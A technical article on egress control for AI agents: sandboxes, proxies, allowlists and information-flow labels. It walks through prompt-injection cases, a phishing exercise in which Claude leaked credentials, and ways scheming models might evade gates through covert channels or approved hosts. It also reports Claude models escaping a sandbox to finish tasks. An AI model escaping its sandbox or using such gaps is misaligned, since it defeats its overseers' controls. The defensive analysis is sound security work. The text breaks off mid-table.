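# Egress control as a safety layer for AI-generated output leaving a device

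## What egress control is and what it is meant to prevent

Egress control means restricting what may leave a computer or network. The term comes from network security, where ingress is incoming traffic and egress is outgoing traffic. Administrators have mostly worried about ingress. *Prevent data exfiltration*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives two reasons for the neglect of egress: restricting outbound traffic tends to break applications that depend on it, and the risk feels less immediate. AI agents make this neglect more dangerous. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out, in a loop, until the task is done. It may read private files, run code it has just written and contact other machines, for hundreds of steps that nobody reviews.

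In AI, egress control means rules on what may leave a device, enforced by something outside the AI model. A prompt instruction to keep a file private is not egress control, because the model itself would have to enforce it.

The *device* here is the machine or enclosed environment that output leaves, such as a phone, a laptop, a cluster of servers or a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). Where its edge lies is partly a choice. An agent in a virtual machine on a laptop has two edges around it, and a file that moves from the virtual machine to the laptop's desktop has crossed one of them. An *artifact* is a piece of output from an AI system, such as a text, an image, a program or a message. *Egress* is anything that crosses from the device to the outside. The *gate* is the component that every outgoing item must pass through, and it can allow, change, delay or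 block the item.

Sending a friend a picture is egress, and so is loading a web page, because the browser has to send a request before anything comes back. An agent with permission to browse therefore already has permission to send data. Each request contains at least the address of the page and can contain much more. Someone who types a list of symptoms into a search box sends that list to the search company. Submitting a restaurant booking form sends out a name and a date, and also causes the restaurant to hold a table.

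*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) explains the reason for putting a guard at the network edge: most of the ways an agent can change anything ultimately need an outbound request. The survey lists only one paper in that category. Egress rules can't stop harm that needs no outbound request, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a thesis.

### What makes a gate trustworthy

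*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the classic account of the malicious user, someone who is authorized to use a system and can write and run programs on it. The study was done for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Defending against such a user was harder than keeping outsiders away from the machine, which had been the usual defense until then. An AI agent is in much the same position as this user.

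Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a checkpoint that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. The list is like a grid, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the allowed kinds of use (read, write, execute) in the cells. The checkpoint must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter it can make it pass anything. It must always be invoked, because any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely; otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

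Commercial systems of the day did not provide reliable checks. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check did not apply when the operating system acted on a user's behalf. Even if the operating system counted as the checkpoint, it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which Anderson thought far too many to verify.

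The wording has barely changed since. *AC-25* on csf.tools, copied from the security catalog of NIST, the US standards agency, has all three requirements. However, NIST does not include the control in its low, moderate or high baselines for ordinary systems.

AI agents make each requirement harder to meet. Many defenses check the tools an agent has declared, so they miss scripts that the agent writes and runs itself. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) instead puts its gate at the edge of a virtual machine, where tool calls, typed commands and the agent's own scripts all appear as the same file and network operations. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four open-source assistants that run on the user's own machine. In all four, the file-access checks ran at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker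 who subverts that code is well placed to tamper with the checks.

It is difficult to keep the gate small enough to check. A language model can make flexible decisions about what may leave the device, but nobody can test one exhaustively. *Tether* (2026) describes a gate whose policy comes with a machine-checked proof, and a separate engine that infers from the agent's low-level operations whether the agent is reading, copying or uploading. This separation seems right, although a gate with a proven policy can still let the wrong thing out if the engine's inference is mistaken.

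Hempel and colleagues also use a language model, but only for cases that fixed rules cannot settle. Their gate can release, refuse or defer an item. A deferred item waits at the edge while the agent keeps working, and the model or a person decides on it later, after seeing more of the agent's behavior. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the gate cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent finished about as many ordinary tasks as it did with no defense. A strict version that refused everything the rules could not confirm as safe was not measurably safer, and the agent completed only 42.7% of its ordinary tasks. These results suggest that when a gate keeps an agent from finishing ordinary tasks, it is largely because the gate is forced to decide too early.

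### What a rule can turn on

An egress gate needs two properties, which Hempel and colleagues call confinement and authorization. Confinement means that nothing leaves except through the gate, and authorization means that the gate releases only what it should. Confinement is an old goal, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as letting a borrowed program use data while making sure the program cannot release it. Authorization rules can depend on where the item is going, what it contains, how much has already left, and on whose authority it is sent.

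Whether an employee's agent should be allowed to email a spreadsheet depends on four things: whether the address is inside the company, whether the sheet holds lunch orders or salaries, whether it is the only attachment of the day or the thousandth this hour, and whether the employee asked for it or a line in a stranger's email prompted it. An item can pass on any three of these and still fail on the fourth.

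The questions also differ in the information a gate needs to answer them. Hempel and colleagues write each crossing as an event, *e* = (*ch*, *dir*, *op*, *obj*, *v*), which gives the channel, direction, operation, outside party or file concerned, and content. A gate can apply simple rules about destination (*obj*) or content (*v*) to a single event. Quantity is a property of the whole sequence of events, *e*₁*e*₂…*e*ₙ, so a gate must keep a record of earlier events to limit it. The event does not include authority, so the gate has to infer it from where the data came from and what the user asked for. Hempel and colleagues concede that users can rarely spell out their intentions in advance.

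Destination rules are the easiest to write, but they can let data reach an attacker through an approved address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an agent that sent a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The gate correctly identified the service as an approved destination. Anthropic fixed this by adding a rule about authority, which checks the credentials on each request.

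### Where the trouble starts

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents by their source. A user may misuse the agent, maliciously or carelessly. An outsider may hijack it. The model itself may also misbehave by taking a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its Claude models break out of a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach) to finish a task. The company expects better models to make fewer plain mistakes but also to find more routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. It therefore does not assume that the risk from misbehavior shrinks as models improve.

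Hijacking usually works by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something the agent will read and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who gets a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve their CV by hiding an instruction in it. The paper contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, which programmers learned to prevent by enforcing the boundary between commands and data. A language model has no such boundary because it only predicts what comes next in a run of text. This makes it "inherently confusable", and the flaw may never have a complete fix. Training does help. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, a model it has since superseded, about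 0.1% of the time on a single try and 5–6% of the time after a hundred adaptive tries. The larger figure matters more when an attacker can keep trying. David C advises putting more of the effort into fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do once someone has fooled it, and a gate on egress is one such limit.

AI control is safety work that tries to limit the damage a model can do even if it is working against its overseers. It prepares for the possibility that alignment work, most of which tries to give models the right aims, has failed without anyone noticing. Egress matters here because a model trying to smuggle out a secret, or a copy of itself, would have to get it across a boundary. A defense against injection will not necessarily stop such a model. Hempel and colleagues claim confinement even against a fully adversarial agent, but their authorization rules assume a weaker adversary,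 an agent that obeys planted instructions but does not deliberately disguise data to hide where it came from. They also leave out covert channels, which are routes for passing information that the designers never meant for communication. A scheming model is the sort of adversary that would disguise data and use covert channels.

A leak can be hard to attribute to a single source. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher playing an external attacker tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent login credentials outside. Claude completed the transfer in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from a legitimate user, and Anthropic's defenses inside the model had nothing unusual to detect. An egress control can block such a transfer regardless of who caused it.

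The main attraction of egress control is that it works regardless of why an output is harmful, but this advantage disappears when the wrongdoer owns the device. Anderson's monitor depends on an authority above the user. Hempel and colleagues treat both the person who sets the task and the person who writes the policy as trusted. On a personal phone or laptop, one person often does both and may be able to switch the gate off.

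### Three harms, five cases

Failures at the edge can also be grouped by the kind of harm they cause. A leaked secret can do harm because of who learns it. An outgoing action can do harm because a machine or institution elsewhere responds to it. Released content can do harm through its effect on the people who see it or appear in it. Five cases cover these three kinds of harm.

Egress control is meant to prevent leaks such as a hijacked assistant emailing out a secret. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to work email, chats and files, came close to this in 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that security researchers showed an email the target never opened could lead Copilot to leak private data. One of the boundaries that failed was a documented block on outbound traffic from a sandbox. Microsoft patched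 the flaws between September 17 and November 15, and the researchers know of no real attacks.

An agent asked to compare insurance policies might submit a form that cancels the user's existing policy. Nobody has hijacked the agent, the insurer's website is a legitimate destination, and the data is the user's own, but the user did not authorize the cancellation. A gate can hold the request before it leaves the device, but cannot recall it once the insurer has received it.

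One threat is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The device in this case is a cluster of servers, and the thief might be a foreign intelligence service, an employee or conceivably the model itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for networks that develop and run AI models, prohibits all external network connections. It also adopts a NIST control against exfiltration, the unauthorized transfer of data out of a protected environment. The control's suggested techniques include monitoring for traffic of an unexpected type or volume.

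A device's owner might use a model to make a fake intimate image of someone and send it to a friend's phone. The model's output is what the user asked for, no secret has leaked in the ordinary sense, and the person depicted has no say over the device or its rules. Because the owner authorized the transfer, an egress gate would have to judge the image by its content, recognizing from the picture alone what it depicts and whether the person agreed to it.

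A generated political picture can spread as real even if its maker meant it as a joke and labeled it as one, and the first recipient understood that. The damage happens several copies later, on devices whose gates, if they have any, have no information about the picture's origin. The first device can still attach signed metadata or a watermark as evidence of where the picture came from. Research on agent security offers little help with this case or with the intimate image. Hempel and colleagues, for instance, exclude any harm caused by an agent's response text alone.

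## Rules about where output may go: sandboxes, proxies and allowlists

To limit which destinations an agent's programs may contact, a sandbox must leave them only one way out, and a gate at that exit must check each destination against a list of permitted ones. For web traffic, the gate is usually a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. The list is called an allowlist if the gate refuses every destination not on it.

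### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyze a spreadsheet, and the agent writes a shell command to download a package from pypi.org, a public library of Python software. Anthropic documents what happens to that command if the user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox.

The operating system runs the command inside the sandbox. On Linux, the command gets a private network with no link to the real one. On a Mac, the system by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Every process the command starts inherits these limits, so a script the agent has just written is as restricted as a standard tool. Most web tools get the proxy's address from a standard setting. A tool that ignores the setting, as most database drivers do, tries to connect directly and fails.

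Outside a sandbox, a program connecting to pypi.org normally first asks a name server for the site's numeric address. This lookup is itself egress because it sends the name to an outside machine. E2B's *Internet access*, a guide to one company's rented sandboxes, warns that allowing traffic to a public name server leaves a gap. In Claude Code, the command can't reach a name server and instead gives the name to the proxy, which does the lookup later.

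The proxy compares the name with its lists of denied and allowed domains. If the name is on neither, the user or an automated classifier decides, or the proxy refuses the connection, depending on the settings. Once a name is approved, the proxy looks up its IP address and refuses to connect if the name leads only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses. Without this check, which earlier versions of Claude Code lacked, an approved name could lead to an internal service, such as the one that gives a cloud computer its credentials.

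The last step is to log each attempted connection. The sandboxes in Microsoft's *Control egress*, a guide for Azure cloud customers, record the time, the host and the decision. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a shared exit for many agents, where the log also has to show which sandbox sent each request. A log is less help when the controls have approved a request they should have blocked. Anthropic points out that after a hijacked agent has leaked data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

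### Default deny and its price

Under default deny, the gate refuses any request that no rule covers. Allowing everything except a list of bad destinations leaves gaps, because nobody can list them all and an attacker can register a new web address in minutes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends default deny. The standard sandbox of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, keeps the network off until the user turns it on.

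Allowlists for agents usually contain domain names. Many firewalls filter by IP address instead, but *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) explains that the addresses behind an online service keep changing. A list of addresses therefore goes out of date.

The same rules can produce opposite results depending on how a gate resolves conflicts between them. Suppose an administrator first allows every subdomain of example.com and then denies files.example.com. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a denial always overrides a permission, so the gate blocks traffic to files.example.com. In Microsoft's sandboxes, the first matching rule applies, so the gate allows the traffic.

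Default deny makes work harder for agents, which constantly need resources from the internet. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on the same 89 tasks under increasingly strict rules. The strictest setting combined an allowlist of 205 domains with read-only system files and no administrator rights. Seven tasks became impossible, only one of them because of the network rule alone. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights had already lowered it to 66.9%, so the allowlist and the other restrictions together lowered it by a further 1.8 points.

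The agents ran into the network rule more often than any other, in 500 of 2,051 trials and about ten times in each of those. They seldom gave up. On two tasks that the researchers studied closely, the agent usually abandoned the blocked route and built what it needed another way, and the median cost of a run roughly tripled. So default deny can cause only a tolerable drop in the success rate and still greatly increase computing costs, at least with an allowlist as permissive as this one.

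### What a proxy can see in encrypted traffic

TLS, the encryption used for HTTPS, prevents the proxy from reading the type of request, the contents or any of the page address beyond the host name. The proxy can still see which host the program is connecting to, when, and roughly how much data goes each way.

The host name that a program gives a proxy may be false. Claude Code's proxy relies on that name by default, and Anthropic concedes that hostile code may be able to name an approved host and reach a different one. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a system for testing coding agents that is designed to stop them from cheating. Its proxy also reads the host name at the start of the encrypted connection, and refuses the connection if that name is for a different host.

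To see more, the proxy has to pose as the destination and decrypt the request. It then applies its rules, encrypts the request again and sends it on. Programs accept this only if they trust the proxy's certificate, so the operator has to install that certificate in the sandbox. The sandboxes in the Beam report needed it in several places, because some programming languages keep their own lists of trusted certificates. Common package managers also had to be configured to use it.

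An inspecting proxy can apply rules to individual requests. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training AI by reinforcement learning, describes rules that match a request's host, path and type. When the proxy refuses a request, it immediately returns the reason so that the agent's tools don't hang. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a simpler restriction that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally only read data. This blocks most form submissions and ordinary uploads, but it is much weaker against leaks because the address in a read request can contain private data.

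Inspection also makes a flaw in the proxy more serious, because passwords and private messages pass through it in readable form. A proxy that can decrypt requests does not necessarily filter their content. Claude Code has an experimental option to decrypt traffic, for example, but it is meant for handling credentials and adds no content filter.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

An agent that publishes code or uses a paid service needs a key to prove whom it works for. Anyone who steals the key can use it from another machine while it remains valid. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents in healthcare, describes an audit that found 12 such keys in a startup file on an agent's machine. The remedy was a separate container that holds the keys and adds them to requests, so the agent's own container never has them.

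Claude Code can do something similar with placeholders. A command in the sandbox receives a meaningless string in place of the key, and the proxy swaps in the real key when the request goes to a host that the user has approved for it. If the command sends the string anywhere else, the recipient gets only the placeholder. If the user names no hosts for a key, the proxy inserts the real key for every host on the allowlist. The swap works only if the proxy decrypts the traffic. Otherwise the host receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the key is not exposed.

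If a proxy hides a key from an agent but attaches it to every request, a hijacked agent can still do anything the key allows. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement for agents that run in the company's cloud. The agent's tools present a limited credential to a proxy, which checks what the agent is sending to GitHub, the code-hosting site, before attaching the real key. In particular, the proxy checks that the agent is changing only the branch the user has chosen.

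### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described three ways of isolating Claude that differ in what the agent can reach and who has to watch it.

On claude.ai, the chat website, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The code can't touch the user's computer, but it might damage Anthropic's infrastructure or another customer's session, so much of the work before launch was ordinary server security. Users wait briefly while the container starts, and the isolation makes the agent less useful, because Claude can't open files on the user's machine and the container's files disappear after the session.

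Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, inside the operating-system sandbox described above. Commands can read most of the computer, but by default they can write only to the project folder and a few other places, and they start with no approved network destinations. The sandbox adds little delay. It cut permission prompts by 84% because Claude Code no longer had to ask about commands that would stay inside it. Fewer prompts may help because people who see many tend to approve them without much thought, but the 84% figure measures interruptions and is weak evidence of safety. The sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in file and web tools, or the helper programs that connect it to other software. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside, so the user has to understand shell commands well enough to judge the request.

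Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a full virtual machine with its own operating system. On the user's computer, the code can reach only a folder the user has selected and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

This design has the greatest drawbacks. The user has to wait for a full virtual machine to start, and in the first version any failure at startup made Cowork unusable, because the agent itself ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop out and left only code execution inside, which it says had little effect on security. It also moved the local helper programs out, and treats them like any other software the user might install. A user who adds such helpers extends the agent's reach beyond the selected folder.

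The virtual machine also hides Cowork's activity from the security software that many companies use to monitor programs on employees' computers. This software detects the virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect what runs inside it. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring.

None of the designs keeps the user's data away from the company that runs the model. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that users' prompts, and any files Claude reads, go to Anthropic or another model provider with or without a sandbox.

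### When the user delivers the attack

In a phishing exercise, Claude sent out an employee's login credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the figure doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed in general, but it does show that the first success was not a fluke. Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. It concluded that only limits in the environment would have prevented this: an egress rule that blocks the transfer whatever its purpose, and a file rule that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach.

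"Only" may be slightly too strong. Training could make a model reluctant to send credentials to an unfamiliar server no matter who asks. But that reluctance, like training against prompt injection, can fail when an attacker keeps trying.

Claude Code's own sandbox might stop such a transfer, depending on its settings. The sandbox is off by default. Even when it is on, commands can read credential files unless the user has protected them, and a request to an unfamiliar host can lead to a permission prompt. In the exercise, that prompt would have gone to the person who had just fallen for the phish. A stricter setting refuses unlisted hosts without asking. Anthropic's conclusion therefore applies best to rules that the user cannot waive on the spot.

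### An approved address is a set of functions

After data leaked through its own approved service, Anthropic began to think of each allowlist entry as permission for the agent to use every function offered at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations.

Approving a code-hosting site so that an agent can download libraries usually also allows the agent to publish files and post comments there. The 205 domains on the allowlist in *Permission Denied* include large parts of Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, where anyone can rent storage. Davidovich and colleagues were measuring the drawbacks of their rules and make no claims about how well the rules protect, but one of their tasks illustrates the problem. It needed a model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, which was not on the list. The researchers showed that the task was still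 possible by fetching identical files from Amazon storage, which the list allowed.

The Avalon-M1 project had a similar problem with a public service that distributes packages for the Go programming language. Agents needed the service for their repair tasks, but it would also supply later versions of the project they were meant to repair. The policy therefore blocks that project and its copies in rules that come before the one allowing the service.

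Houlamy and colleagues trace the difficulty to a mismatch. A task needs certain operations, such as downloading one package, but a proxy that can't see inside the traffic can only allow access to whole hosts. Operators can narrow the gap with rules about individual requests or by limiting what an allowed host offers. In SplitBench, agents reach their language model through a relay that by default forwards only requests for the model's output. This blocks other features the model provider may offer, such as file storage, where one agent could leave material for another, and web searches that run on the provider's machines and never pass through SplitBench's proxy. The operators in the Beam report can redirect requests for packages to an internal copy, so that the agent contacts fewer outside services.

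Cowork's allowlist includes Anthropic's own service, but a proxy in Cowork's virtual machine passes requests to that service only if they carry the credential issued to that machine. The proxy has to be there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. This puts part of the gate in the same virtual machine as the code it guards against, so whether it meets Anderson's requirement that a gate be tamper-proof depends on the protections inside that machine.

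For each service, someone has to find out what an address can do before approving it, and check again when the provider adds a feature.

### Rules that fail without warning

A sandbox can have a sensible allowlist and fail to enforce it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the open-source package that underlies Claude Code's sandbox. Versions before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce the network limits when the allowlist was empty, which should be the strictest setting. Ordinary use would be unlikely to reveal such a flaw, because programs run more smoothly without the limits.

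Blaxel, another company that rents out sandboxes, warns that its domain filter works only on tools that respect the standard proxy setting. Traffic from other tools goes out unfiltered. Claude Code's sandbox leaves those tools with no connection. This is annoying for users, who find out immediately, but much safer.

Several products in current use have settings with similar surprises:

| Situation | What happens | Source |
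| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code's sandbox is on, but a component it needs is missing | Commands run without a sandbox, unless the user has told Claude Code to quit in that case | Anthropic |
| A user restricts the domains that Claude Code's shell commands may reach | The restriction does not cover the built-in tool for fetching web pages | Anthropic |
| A user sends Claude Code's traffic through a proxy of their own | Claude Code's allowlist no longer applies to that traffic | Anthropic |
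| An Azure sandbox uses partial traffic inspection | Deny rules do not work | Microsoft |
| An update to an E2B sandbox omits the list of permitted name servers | The list goes back to the default, a public name server | E2B |

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, complains that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the sandboxes. Users can find out some of what the documentation leaves out by running their own tests.

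A test of the gate needs one host it should block and another it should allow. Someone who tries only the blocked host can't tell whether the gate stopped the request or the connection was broken. Microsoft recommends waiting for a new policy to take effect, trying both hosts from inside the sandbox, and then checking the log. The test also has to take the same route as the agent's commands. A command that a user types into Claude Code usually runs outside the sandbox, so Anthropic advises users to have Claude run the test.

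Davidovich and colleagues automated this. Before each trial, their system tried forbidden operations, tried to get around the rules in other ways, such as starting a second process, and confirmed that permitted operations still worked. If a required check failed, the system replaced the sandbox. Running such checks is also a good habit outside research, since a software update can change how a sandbox behaves.

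Testing each of an agent's tools separately is also worthwhile. Pirch and colleagues argue that the same egress controls should cover web browsing, messaging, email, shell commands and add-on programs, but found that only some agents have even basic network filtering.

Operators can test a new policy in a log-only mode, which Avalon-M1 also provides. The proxy lets every request through and records the ones it would have refused. Operators can then see which legitimate requests the policy would block, but if they forget to switch the mode off, the policy will not block anything.

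Tests like these show whether a gate enforces its list, but not whether the list is a good one. The sandbox that leaked data through an approved destination would probably have passed them all.

### Limiting reach whatever the model intends

Sandboxes contribute to AI control by limiting what a model is able to do, whereas training and instructions change what it tends to do. For example, a model cannot send out a credential that never enters its sandbox, even if it tries to.

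How well these limits work depends on who can lift them. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox can run a command unsandboxed, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can cause this to happen. A scheming model could presumably try persuasion too. Administrators can turn off Claude's option to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In Cowork's original design, no component had the authority to make an exception.

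Houlamy and colleagues distinguish the isolation mechanism, which enforces a boundary, from the policy, which defines what may cross it. Strengthening a virtual machine doesn't fix a carelessly written allowlist, and an agent that breaks out through an operating system flaw can bypass even a careful one. Agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations exploited both kinds of weakness in 2026.

In Anthropic's experience, widely used components such as the virtual-machine software held up, and the failures were in parts it had built itself, including its allowlist proxy. Outsiders have spent years attacking the standard components, which gives them a record that a new proxy lacks. A developer preparing for a hostile model would therefore be wise to write as little of its own egress-control code as possible.

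Even perfect egress controls must let the agent deliver its work. Anthropic warns that an agent with write access to a project's files can alter the code there, whatever sandbox it runs in. If a programmer later copies that code to another machine, the agent's allowlist does not restrict where it goes.

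## Rules that follow the data: labels and information-flow control

A recipient may be allowed to see one file but not another. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco has also written, and he is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. If Alex and Marco often email each other, a sensible allowlist would include Marco's address, and a gate that checks only destinations would let the agent send him the figures.

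The gate can stop that reply only if it has a record of where the contents came from. Information-flow control labels data and allows it to move only where the labels permit. Software outside the model attaches the labels, carries them along as the agent works and checks them before each action.

### Two labels and one rule

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data. It can be as simple as "public" or "secret", or a list of permitted readers. An integrity label records how far to trust the data, which mostly means whether an attacker could have written it. The two are independent. A stranger's web page is public and untrusted, and a company's payroll file is secret and trusted.

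Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, state the rule for both labels. Data may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

*C*(*s*) ⊑ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*d*) ⊑ *I*(*s*),

where *C* is the confidentiality level, *I* is the integrity level and ⊑ means "is no higher than". Under the first condition, the destination must have clearance for data at least this secret. Under the second, the data must be at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. Both conditions come from military and computer security research of the 1970s. With reader lists, the first condition becomes simpler: everyone who would receive the data must be on its list.

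A destination can be a tool as well as a person. A weather report from an unknown website may go to anyone, but it should not determine the account number in a bank transfer.

### How labels combine

When an agent mixes sources, the result takes the strictest combination of their labels. Only people who could read every source may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy source. For sources with reader lists *R*₁ to *Rₙ* and trust levels *t*₁ to *tₙ*, the combined label is

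(*R*₁ ∩ … ∩ *Rₙ*, min(*t*₁, …, *tₙ*)).

In Microsoft's example, Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's. If an agent reads both emails and then writes a reply, the reply's reader list is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the gate will not automatically send it to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the list would be {Alex, Marco} and the gate could send him the reply.

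Software can often trace which inputs affected which outputs in an ordinary program, but nobody can do this precisely for a language model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that anything a model writes may depend on everything it has read. This assumption is crude, but it helps against a model working against its overseers, because if the model hides a secret in innocent-looking text, the text still inherits the secret's label.

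### A hijacked assistant, step by step

Suppose Rosa asks an assistant to read her medical record, look up what a clinic wants to know about new patients, and email the clinic a short history. She provides the clinic's email address herself. The web page the assistant finds contains an attacker's instruction to send the record to a different address.

The label on the assistant's working material changes as it reads:

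| What the assistant has read so far | Trust | Who may read the result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Rosa's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The request and the medical record | Trusted | Rosa and the clinic |
| The request, the record and the web page | Untrusted | Rosa and the clinic |

The assistant now drafts an email, and the gate applies two rules that Costa and colleagues propose. An action with consequences may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced the choice of action or its details. Information may go only to people on its reader list.

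An email to the attacker fails both rules. The clinic is on the reader list, but an email to it still fails the rule about trust, because the web page might have changed what the email contains, for instance by leading the assistant to leave out an allergy. A gate that enforces both rules therefore blocks both the attack and the email Rosa asked for.

Microsoft's sample policy for workplace chat messages is more lenient. It allows a message if the agent has read nothing untrusted, or if every recipient may already read the contents. Otherwise, the user must approve it. Under this policy, the clinic gets its email, possibly with errors the attacker introduced, but the agent needs the user's approval to write to the attacker. The first condition also lets users share secrets on purpose when no outsider could have influenced the agent.

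Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a similar case in which an agent sorts bug reports for a public software project. One report contains a planted instruction to publish a file of passwords and keys. The gate lets the agent read the file, since reading it discloses nothing to outsiders, but everything the agent has read now counts as private. When the agent tries to post a public comment, the gate blocks it without having to recognize the planted text as an attack.

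When one tool both reads and sends data, the gate has to check the label that the call would produce. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that opens a confidential finance document and emails it in a single step. The agent has read nothing secret before the call, so a gate that checks only the current label would approve the call, and the problem would be detected only after the email had been sent.

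### Planning without reading: CaMeL

Rosa's assistant got stuck because the model that decided what to do had read the hostile page. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 with Google DeepMind, keeps such material away from the planning model. *CaMeLoT*, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) wrote to extend the system, explains how CaMeL works.

A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted material. It has no tools and can only fill in values for the plan, such as a name or a date. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, then runs the plan and makes the tool calls. Text planted in the untrusted material can change a value but can't add a step to the plan.

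An attacker may only need to change a value. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the plan is to read the messages in a chat channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. A hostile message in the channel can't change the text that is sent, but it could supply the attacker's address in place of Bob's.

For this reason CaMeL also attaches permissions, which it calls capabilities, to each value to record where the value came from and who may read it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) follows an address through a program of this kind and finds that the address still has its untrusted label when it reaches the "to" field. Each tool has its own policy, a small piece of code that checks the permissions before the tool runs. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would stop the message to the attacker, but it would also stop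 a message to Bob's real address, because that address would have come from the same untrusted channel.

*ToolFence* (2026) compared several defenses and found CaMeL much slower than those that only add a prompt or a filter. CaMeL also checks each tool call only when the plan reaches it, so an agent can work for an hour before CaMeL blocks the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks every path through the plan before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, the extension returns it to the planner to guide the repair.

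### Hiding only what would lower the label: FIDES

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planner work step by step and see the results of its actions, as most agents do. When a tool returns data that would make the planner's label stricter, FIDES stores the data under a variable name and shows the planner only the name.

The planner can do a lot without reading the contents of its variables. To forward three emails to a colleague, it only has to pass the variable that holds them to the messaging tool. To send a summary, it can have an isolated model write one and pass that on unread. In Rosa's case, an isolated model could read the web page and the record and draft the history, while the planner takes the clinic's address from her request. The policy can require a trusted recipient and still accept a message body that depends on untrusted text. An attacker could then distort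 the email, but it would still go to the clinic.

This stops working when the next step depends on the hidden data. For example, a user might ask the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. The planner then needs some information from the emails, and FIDES lets it query the isolated model for a yes-or-no answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat settings. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on. The unprotected agent completed 84% of ordinary tasks, the same agent with label checks completed 42%, and FIDES completed 50% (simple averages over the four settings). Hiding data therefore recovered only about a fifth of the tasks lost to the checks. A stronger model, o1, made better use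 of the variables, and FIDES's lead over the plain agent with checks doubled from 8 to 16 percentage points.

The result of zero attacks also depended on very good labels. A field was marked as untrusted if the benchmark planted an attack in it anywhere, and someone protecting a real inbox has no list of the fields attackers will use.

Microsoft has since released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and has worked with GitHub on experimental support in the Copilot command-line agent.

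### FlowSeal, SPA and APPA

Three systems from 2026 take these ideas in different directions. They were built for different threats, so their scores cannot be ranked against each other:

| System | Test | Attack result | Tasks completed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
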